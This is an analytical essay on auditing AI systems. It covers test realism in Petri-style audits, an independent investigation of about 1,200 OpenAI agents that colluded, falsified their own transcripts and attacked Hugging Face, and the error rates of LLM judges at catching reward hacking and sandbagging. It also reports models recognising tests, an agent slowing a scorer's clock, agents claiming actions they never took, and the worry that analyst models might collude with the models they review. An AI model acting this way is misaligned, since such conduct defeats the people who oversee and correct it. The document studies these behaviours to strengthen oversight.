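For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back implausible ones for rewriting. People also revised the seeds, adding names and places and removing explicit mentions of a lack of oversight. Together, the two measures cut voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3% on Claude models, compared with 37.2% for the filter alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. Some models also took less unprompted initiative. After reading those transcripts, the researchers concluded that the models had probably overlooked the opportunities to misbehave because these were now so well hidden among ordinary material.

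Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed. If a seed tests what a model does with secret information and unusual powers, the scenario has to include both, however suspicious they look.

Ahlqvist and colleagues use two methods to make audits more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message at every turn. A copy of the target model criticises each version, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, so that its system prompt and tools are genuine.

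To measure realism, they showed the target model an audit transcript and a transcript of real use and asked which was more realistic. An audit transcript indistinguishable from real use would be chosen 50% of the time.

| Target model | All scenarios: Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: Petri | With DISH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
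| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone in coding scenarios. But Opus 4.8, a stronger model than Sonnet 4.6, still recognised the critique-refined audits 93% of the time, and newer models will probably recognise them even more often. The test is strict, because a model that can pick out the audit from a pair may not identify it as an audit when shown it alone.

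Critique refinement adds realism, but for about the same money the auditor could have had 235 turns instead of 30, and the worst conversations from those longer audits were more alarming than any that critique refinement produced. For now, longer audits are the better choice for a user who wants to find as many faults as possible. Realism matters more to a user whose audit found no faults and who wants to know whether to trust that result.

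Realistic audits also found different faults. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm that was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken. A firm that uses a model for office work would probably care more about these faults than about how the model responds to an obviously malicious user.

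Other researchers start from recorded work, so the auditor has less to invent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) lets an audit continue from a real, harmless, public coding session. LURE, an earlier method it describes, replays a real session and adds a single request at the end. However, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor draws out can depend on the context it is given, so two firms with different records might get different results from the same model.

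Firms that use models have an advantage here over most outside auditors. A software firm has its own system prompts, tools and session logs, and can start its audits from sessions in which the model failed. A hospital that built its own chatbot has the same material, but would first have to remove patients' details.

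## A $400,000 investigation carried out largely by AI

Petri and Bloom generate the conversations they score, so their users decide how much there will be to read. An auditor investigating an incident can't control how much material it produced. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began sending each other messages. Together they looked for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

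OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier questioned tests on planted flaws, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

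The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face, which could see only its own side of the attack, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. The article gives the goal as stealing the test's solutions. The three investigators, who could also read the agents' written reasoning, concluded instead that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many agents were already confident that their own task was impossible. They were often right, since the makers of the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require.

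OpenAI can act on an explanation like that, for instance by removing the impossible tasks, but nobody confirmed it with an experiment. The obvious experiment would be to give the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks and compare what it does. However, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so the investigators could read its transcripts but not query it.

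OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, including what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid what they did. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

### Three visits and a growing pile of evidence

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back twice, each time giving it more material and permission to process it faster.

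| Visit | Transcripts available | Message records | Permitted speed (tokens per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | About 150,000 entries, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | 400 million |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Reassembled, they came to over 70,000 messages and files.

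The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million, which is a guess, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly 10 million pages of 500 words. Reading them all once would take 2.7 hours at the first speed limit and 16 minutes at the last. The speed limit therefore determines how many questions a team can investigate across all the transcripts during a two-day visit.

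The extra transcripts changed the conclusions more than the extra speed did. OpenAI had assembled the early set by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the team had an analysis agent draw 100 messages at random and search the set for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysis agent found the matching transcript for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied the rest, using a simple search for every agent that had accessed the main message board.

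On the full set, the same test found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. Counting the probable authors, the true share of messages whose author the test can find is at least 95% (one-sided 95% limit). Any auditor who receives a selection of records from a provider could repeat this cheap check if there is a second set of records to compare with the first.

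Without the third visit, the published account would have been seriously incomplete. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team didn't learn until that visit how the work was organised or that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. For most of the investigation, the team thought the name of the agent that coordinated much of the activity referred to a phase in one of the projects.

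### Who did what

The people negotiated access, asked for data, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, decided what to look for and wrote the report. They also read many of the messages, along with selected stretches of transcript. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did nearly everything else, often by managing large trees of sub-agents. OpenAI first had to switch off the model's cybersecurity filters, which were interfering with the analysis.

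The team mainly used what it called a classifier sweep. They described a behaviour, such as an agent helping others to the detriment of its own task, and had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in stretches short enough to read at once. For each stretch, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated them from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, sent sub-agents back to the transcripts with questions, and wrote up its conclusions. People on the team then read the write-up and looked up some of the passages.

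The team ran twelve sweeps over the full set. They had little time to read the results of three sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and evading security checks, and they skimmed those of a fourth. In all, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading 1,000 pages at two minutes each takes 33 hours and costs $5,000 in wages at $150 an hour, which is little compared with the computing bill. But 33 hours is a large part of six days, and it doesn't include time to check the analysis.

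Some of the agents' work could be checked against known answers, and it held up fairly well. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so nobody could tell which agent had acted first. An analysis agent found places where an agent had happened to see a clock, and wrote a script that filled in the times between them. If the clock showed t₁ at step k₁ and t₂ at step k₂, the estimated time of a step k in between is

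t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁)(k − k₁)/(k₂ − k₁).

The team tested this by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates matched them to within a few minutes. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any.

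### The errors

The agents did worse at work that called for judgement. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another described several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, found some good examples of conflict between agents but also made many claims that proved unfounded when checked.

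The sweeps produced false positives and also missed real cases. One sweep for agents that had considered warning a human about what was going on returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. Another sweep, for falsified transcripts, found at least 96, about 7% of the total, but missed some that the team knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsification entirely.

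The results also depended heavily on how a question was worded. Under a strict classifier, 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser criteria that included some related behaviour raised the figure to around 50%.

The most worrying errors were in the summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the submission and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have too.

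Greenblatt described the analysis agents' output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", and semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". One cause that better prompts won't remove, he said, is that a single analysis agent can read only a tiny fraction of such a record, so it has to rely on its sub-agents' summaries, much as the human investigators rely on the agent's summaries. The team checked the most important claims by hand and asked the agents to present their evidence in a form a person could follow.

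Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) picked up the joke, and warned that even this account may be incomplete.

### A model that audits its own kind

GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Using it as the analyst weakens the evidence even if its analysis was honest, because a model that accepts an excuse while working may accept the same excuse when reading about it. The case of the malicious code shows that a second opinion from the same model adds little.

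The analysis agents may also have been dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and Wijk and colleagues point out that reading these transcripts might have put the idea of colluding into the analysis agents' context. They noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysis agents. In *Digital pantograph*, the novelist Robin Sloan imagines how easily a sneaky model could read all the messages of its "cousins" and report that there was nothing to see.

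This problem affects some findings more than others. If an analysis agent quotes an agent admitting that an attack is out of scope, a person can look up the passage, so the analyst's motives don't matter. Claims that something did not happen are much weaker. Wijk and colleagues report that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, but this rests largely on sweeps that found few examples. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but their scans were still under way.

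A small calculation shows how much a biased reader costs. Let π be the probability, before anyone looks, that a behaviour is somewhere in the record, and let r be the analyst's recall. If a sweep finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is there anyway is

π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + 1 − π].

If π is 30%, an invented figure, and recall is 80%, a sweep that finds nothing lowers the probability to 8%. If the analyst dismisses half of what it should report, recall drops to 40% and the probability falls only to 20%. A second empty sweep by an unrelated model with the same 40% recall would lower it to 13%, but a model that misses the same problems would leave it at 20%, however much computing it used.

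Models from another company would have been a useful addition to the investigation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, readers asked whether the team could have used Claude, or open-weight models whose internals researchers can examine. One pointed out that the investigators had not made clear whether other models were not allowed or too difficult to set up in the time available.

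### Objections and replies

Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. But they believe that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time for each task, would have avoided most of the errors and written something more useful and better calibrated. As a result, they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

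Both statements seem right to me as a matter of arithmetic, if "enough time" applies to single tasks.

A person reading at two minutes a page would need about 325,000 hours to read all the transcripts once. Sorting out one suspicious figure or misleading summary might take an afternoon.

Some readers on LessWrong thought the investigation was too small. One complained that three people had been limited to one week of activity and a fixed list of questions, without access to the model mainly responsible. The same reader thought that using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts was perhaps acceptable now, but would fail catastrophically if the models really were scheming together. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the team back in twice when its first access proved insufficient. That answers the complaint about limited data, but not the objection to relying on GPT-5.6 Sol for the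 analysis.

Another objection was that the agents had started to coordinate before the period under study, so the investigators could not have found out how the coordination began. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May. The reply was that root causes were out of scope. That is true, but it in effect concedes the objection, because the origin of the behaviour is a large part of what an explanatory audit has to explain.

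Readers also disputed the word "independent". OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and it limited the team to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, where the private version had over 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them the credits, and METR says it has received access and tokens from several of the companies whose models it assesses. One critic praised the investigators' work but wanted AI companies to submit, by law if necessary, to investigators with the same powers as those who examine plane crashes.

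Sloan's other objection is that people who have a model read the documents for them miss the new questions they would have thought of while reading. The investigation supports this to some extent. The team added the sweep for falsified transcripts, which produced one of the main findings, only after coming across examples while following up an earlier sweep.

### Why cheaper reading can mean a larger bill

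The investigators used roughly $400,000 in API credits. If each worked 12 hours a day on site (an assumption), their time there came to 216 hours, or $32,400 at $150 an hour. Computing would then account for over 90% of the cost, compared with less than 2% in the invented example of an agent that designs test data. Writing and revising off site would add to the wages, as would the time OpenAI's staff spent collecting data and answering questions.

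Yet the reading was cheap. Twelve sweeps over nearly 10 million pages come to about 117 million pages read, so even if the whole $400,000 had been spent on reading, each page would have cost about a third of a cent. The table compares this with what the same three people could have read in their 216 hours.

| | People only | With analysis agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages read, counting repeats | About 6,500 | About 117 million |
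| Cost per page | $5.00 | $0.0034 |
| Cost of reading | $32,400 | $400,000 |

The price per page falls by a factor of about 1,500, but the number of pages rises by a factor of about 18,000, so the total cost is 12 times as large. The first two figures depend on the guess about transcript length. If the transcripts were shorter, there would be fewer pages at a higher price each, and the total would be the same.

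Without agents, the three people could not have finished even one transcript of average length in their 216 hours. Now that agents can read the whole record, each new question leads to another pass through it, which costs up to $33,000 on these assumptions. Repeating each pass with a second company's model would roughly double that cost, and rerunning it whenever someone improves a prompt might do the same. The record is also long because the agents that produced it were cheap to run in large numbers.

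At the six-day average of about $67,000 a day in credits, a 60-day investigation would cost $4 million. Experiments on the models and a search for causes in the training data, both missing from the August investigation, would add to that cost.

The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, since a provider charges customers more for computing than it spends to supply it. A hospital or a software firm would have to pay the full price, and would need the provider's transcripts before it could start.

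Better records would make these investigations cheaper. The team spent part of its second and third visits estimating when each action took place and working out which agent wrote each message. Future investigators could skip most of that work if providers recorded the time and author of every action.

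## False alarms when models review transcripts

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack couldn't say how often their analysis agents were wrong, because they had no labelled transcripts to test them on. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), the political scientists Hall and Thompson tried to measure this kind of error by repeating a test that METR had run a year earlier. They gave several judge models transcripts that people had already labelled.

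### The transcripts and their labels

METR (2025) built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to check the judge models it had begun using to look for cheating in its own evaluations. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. The labels mostly concern sandbagging and reward hacking (cheating the scoring of a task).

| Kind of transcript | Number |
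| --- | --- |
| Reward hacking, unprompted | 103 |
| Giving up early, unprompted | 32 |
| Reasoning about the nature of the task, unprompted | 15 |
| Other oddities, such as hard-coded answers, unprompted | 34 |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour, on instruction | 1,505 |
| Harmless, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, unchecked | 8,229 |

A transcript can have several labels, so the numbers add up to slightly more than the total.

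METR found the reward hacking in MALT by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and using some automated classification. A person then confirmed each case. MALT probably lacks cheating that left no such trace, so a judge's recall may be higher on it than on other transcripts.

METR also looked for unprompted sandbagging but found little beyond models that gave up early. So it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, and had another model edit references to the instruction out of Claude's private reasoning. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

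The unchecked transcripts are a poor basis for measuring false alarms because METR estimates that 6% of their labels are wrong. A judge that caught 80% of those mislabelled runs and never flagged a harmless one would still appear to have a false-positive rate of 4.8%. METR reported its results only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

### Two tests a year apart

In METR's test, a judge model read each transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. The auditor then chose a threshold, and transcripts that scored above it were flagged. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. METR compared judges at a false-positive rate of 5% because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

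Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt. They reran two of the original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Recall of the best judges at a 5% false-positive rate | METR, 2025 | Hall and Thompson, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the pilot, reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. GPT-5 was already METR's best judge, so the rise from 87% to 98% probably isn't due to better models. The two tests may have used different transcripts, since METR published only 7,179 of them and held back those from private tasks. The sample of 103 cases is also small, so the 95% interval around 87% runs from about 79% to 92%.

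The sandbagging result hardly changed in a year, even with newer judges, perhaps because an agent that pretends to be less able may leave no evidence outside its private reasoning. In METR's earlier experiments, hiding that reasoning from the judges made them worse at spotting sandbagging but not reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code.

Hall and Thompson caution that most of the sandbagging agents had been instructed to sandbag. That makes me more pessimistic about the 80%, because many of these agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to fail. A model that sandbagged without writing that down would be harder to catch, and METR thinks that some sandbagging can't be detected from transcripts.

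Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Their suspicion was probably right, at least about Opus 5, since *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used that model with a different prompt to judge thousands of transcripts.

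### One case caught and one missed

Every judge in the pilot caught a case involving o3, an OpenAI model. The model's task was to build a system that could solve a programming-contest problem in the language Rust. It noticed that its code shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It also explained the trick in its reasoning.

In one bad miss from METR's test, an agent had to make a piece of graphics-card code run faster, but instead slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of 1,000. The agent called this a "performance trick" in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the judge, gave the transcript a score of 0, explaining that the agent had made valid improvements "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment".

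Someone who read that explanation instead of the code would have been reassured about the very point it got wrong. METR expects better prompts and more capable judges to catch more cases like this one, and o4-mini is now an old model. But in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its judges missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR then found by other means.

### When nearly every transcript is harmless

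Recall and the false-positive rate don't tell a reviewer how many flags will be right. That also depends on how common the problem is. If π is the share of transcripts with a real problem, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

A judge with 87% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 90 of MALT's 103 cases of reward hacking and about 51 of its 1,014 checked harmless transcripts, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be right. METR warns that the mix of cases in MALT doesn't show how often models misbehave, and real problems are much rarer in ordinary use.

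Zhang's team at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI agents, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. In SWE-chat, a public collection, the judge found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Hall and Thompson expanded their pilot with a second dataset of risky things that agents did while working for real users, to find out whether AI auditors would be fit for this kind of use.

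Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts and a judge with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of the transcripts are bad, the judge flags 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so 14% of its flags are right. The table also gives the results for a more common problem and a rarer one, assuming that a person takes ten minutes to review each flag. All the figures are invented.

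| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right | Hours to read the flags | Wages per real problem, at $150 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 2,083 | $39 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 958 | $180 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 846 | $1,586 |

Reading all 100,000 transcripts would take 16,667 hours and cost $2.5 million. If 1% of the transcripts are bad, using the judge would cut this to 958 hours and about $144,000, but 200 bad transcripts would go unread. If only 0.1% are bad, people would spend nearly as long reading flagged transcripts and find a tenth as many problems.

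OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms in the pilot for every 2,000 real catches. A judge with the recall and false-positive rate in this example would produce that ratio if 4% of transcripts were bad. If only 1% were bad, it would produce more than six false alarms for each real catch.

A false-positive rate of 5% was workable for METR because its evaluations are fairly small. In an evaluation of 1,000 harmless runs, that rate would produce 50 false alarms, which would take about 8 hours to read. In the example with 1% bad transcripts, the rate would have to fall to 0.8%, with no loss of recall, for half of the flags to be right. METR found that its judges still had a lot of room for improvement at such low rates. One obstacle is that the judges rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so an auditor has few useful thresholds to choose from.

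Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, but are "extremely useful" for estimating how common it is. I agree with the first conclusion. The second holds for common problems, but estimating how often rare ones occur requires knowing the false-positive rate far more precisely than people usually do.

### Estimating how common a problem is

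An auditor who wants to know how common a problem is doesn't have to find every case. The errors only have to be predictable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The flag rate p consists of correct flags and false alarms:

p = rπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (r − f).

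In the example, the judge flags 5,750 of 100,000 transcripts, so p is 5.75%. The formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 1%, which is the true rate, without anyone sorting the real problems from the false alarms.

Suppose the true false-positive rate is 4.5%, but the auditor still assumes 5%. The judge flags 800 bad transcripts and 4,455 harmless ones, so p is 5.255% and the estimate falls to 0.255 / 75, or about 0.3%. An error of half a percentage point in the assumed rate has made the estimate about two thirds too low. If the true false-positive rate were 4%, the estimate would be −0.3%, which is obviously wrong because the share of bad transcripts can't be negative.

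The same error would barely matter for a common problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. People checked 200 skills and found that the classifier had a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, which gave a corrected estimate of 26.5%. If the false-positive rate had been 5.3%, the corrected estimate would have been 26.9%.

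The correction was so small partly by luck. Missed cases and false alarms cancel when the true rate π equals f / (1 − r + f), which is 25% for that classifier and 20% for the judge in the example. The raw flag rate overstates the problem when the true rate is below that point and understates it when the true rate is above.

Auditors can measure r and f by having people label a calibration set, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, but for rare problems the set has to be very large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The judge wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a rate of 3.2% with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%. That interval is far too wide for a problem that affects 1% of cases. Even with MALT's 1,014 checked harmless transcripts,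 a false-alarm rate of 5% would be uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way.

The labelled examples also have to resemble the transcripts under review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that error rates measured on a convenient set of examples can be misleading if the judge makes more mistakes on the riskiest items. It recommends drawing the validation examples by the same random procedure as the main sample and weighting them in the same way. A firm that calibrated its judge on MALT and then used it on customer-service conversations would be going against this advice.

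*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses reusing one calibration for several target models, which is cheaper but assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. If it does, comparing models is easier than estimating their absolute rates, because the false-positive rate cancels. A rise in the flag rate from 5.75% to 6.5% would then mean a one-point rise in the true rate. But if a new model writes in a style that the judge tends to flag, the flag rate could rise by the same amount with no change in the true rate.

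The correction also becomes unstable when r − f is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge in commercial use that caught about 20% of failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. In the paper's illustration, which is not a measurement, a defect rate of 10% reported by such a judge could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. In one part of the data, the judge reported no defects. That result is not evidence of safety unless people have independently labelled some transcripts to check whether the judge can recognise the defects.

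Zhang's 1.9% has a similar problem. If the judge had 80% recall and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, the true rate would be 1.1%. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true rate would be 3.8%. According to the longer account of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the team tested its instructions on 100 random sessions, checked the ones flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. At a rate of 1.9%, 100 sessions contain about two severe cases, which is too few to measure recall. Checking only the flagged sessions also can't reveal what the judge missed.

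### Sampling by hand

A more reliable approach is to have people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts and another of the rest. If a is the share of bad transcripts that people find in the flagged sample and b the share in the unflagged one, the estimate is

π = pa + (1 − p)b.

The auditor doesn't need to know r or f for this. In the example, people reading 500 transcripts from each group would expect to find about 70 bad ones among the flagged and one among the unflagged. The standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from the whole collection. The estimate is still somewhat rough because it depends on whether people happen to find zero, one or three bad transcripts in the unflagged group.

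Reading 1,000 transcripts takes 167 hours and costs $25,000. To get the same precision from the Rogan–Gladen formula, people would have to label about 18,000 harmless transcripts, which would take 3,000 hours. That could be worthwhile only if the auditor could reuse the calibration many times. A hospital could use the sampling method on its chatbot's conversations without access to the model, but clinicians would have to do the reading.

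The 167 hours would show that about 1% of transcripts are bad, but would find only about 71 of the 1,000 bad ones. This is enough to decide whether a problem deserves an explanatory audit, and probably enough to suggest hypotheses, but not enough for a company that has to warn every affected customer.

### Second reviewers

A company that does need to find the cases can reduce false alarms by having a second judge reread the flagged transcripts. The table continues the example in which 1% of transcripts are bad. It assumes that the second judge has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first, and that the two make mistakes independently.

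| Rule | Real problems flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right | Hours of human reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 958 |
| Both judges must flag | 640 | 248 | 72% | 148 |
| Either judge may flag | 960 | 9,653 | 9% | 1,769 |

Requiring both judges to agree saves 810 hours, or about $122,000 in wages. Rereading the 5,750 flagged transcripts costs only about $1,700 in computing, if each has 100,000 tokens and the judge costs $3 per million tokens read. However, the second judge also throws out 160 real problems. A company that accepts a flag from either judge misses only 40 of the 1,000 problems, but pays for nearly twice as much reading as with one judge.

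The assumption that the two judges make independent mistakes is optimistic. If the second judge repeated half of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real problems, 2,475 false alarms would remain, only 23% of the flags would be right, and people would need 533 hours to read all the flags. A second opinion from the same model added little in the Hugging Face investigation. A judge from another company would probably make mistakes that are more independent of the first judge's. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether judges are more lenient toward models from their own company.

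Zhang's team had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the best case for the agent's innocence before deciding whether to overturn a severe flag from the first judge. People reviewed the disagreements and used them to improve the judge's instructions. This method helps against false alarms, but it can't recover cases that the first judge never flagged.

### Training auditors to find nothing

Judges and auditing agents may also raise false alarms because their training rewards them for finding something. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with behaviours planted in their system prompts. When they rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, or for identifying the planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming results or state conclusions it had not established.

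Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. The training also had to include targets with no planted behaviour to keep the false-positive rate low, and in the best version these made up half of each batch. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku also scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives on harmless targets. The harmless half of the training is a one-off cost, which suits a provider better than a hospital. A hospital could still include harmless examples when it tests a judge.

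None of these remedies helps when each transcript looks harmless on its own. A second judge that reads the same transcripts one at a time would miss the problem too. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some misuse campaigns and covert sabotage become visible only when an auditor compares many transcripts, and that giving an agent the whole collection doesn't scale. METR expects that serious sandbagging would also be visible only across many transcripts.

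## Outside auditors at AI companies in late 2026

Outsiders can compare thousands of an AI company's transcripts only if the company provides them. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. All six had signed an accord with the administration in September, with four commitments but no dates.

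| Due by | What each company promised |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | An in-house safety team, an outside auditor, and a published plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for the controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), also called the accord "nonbinding". The auditor's job, in the wording that Reuters quotes, is to "monitor model safety", which a firm could do by running the same benchmarks every month. None of the five commitments requires anyone to find out why a model misbehaves.

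Legislators in three states passed laws on outside audits in 2026. The summary below is based on the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills, so it isn't a neutral source.

| State | Law | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
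| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a state commission study the licensing of auditors, with a bill expected in early 2027 |

Only the Illinois law requires companies to be audited. These are mainly compliance audits, in which the auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own safety procedures. A company could follow every procedure and still not know why its model cheats on programming tasks. California's register may affect people who do explanatory audits. If the state defines "AI audit" broadly, a university team like DeGrave's might have to register before testing a skin-cancer app.

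The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts as evidence that a bad auditor suffers for its mistakes. But Enron paid Andersen's fees, and investors learned of the problems too late. Accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules, whereas the only widely recognised framework for AI risk dates from 2023 and is voluntary.

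### A survey of the record, and a test of the record

METR's proposal of 14 October 2026 would have the assessor do more than check compliance. The assessor would first survey the misbehaviour a company has recorded, then test whether the record understates the risk.

The first step has many known incidents to draw on. By the time METR called for independent investigations after the attack on Hugging Face, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, The Decoder reported. The second step is harder because it concerns incidents that nobody has noticed.

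Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and an assessor could borrow their method. Suppose a company has a list of n₁ incidents. An assessor searches independently and finds n₂, of which m are also on the company's list. The estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

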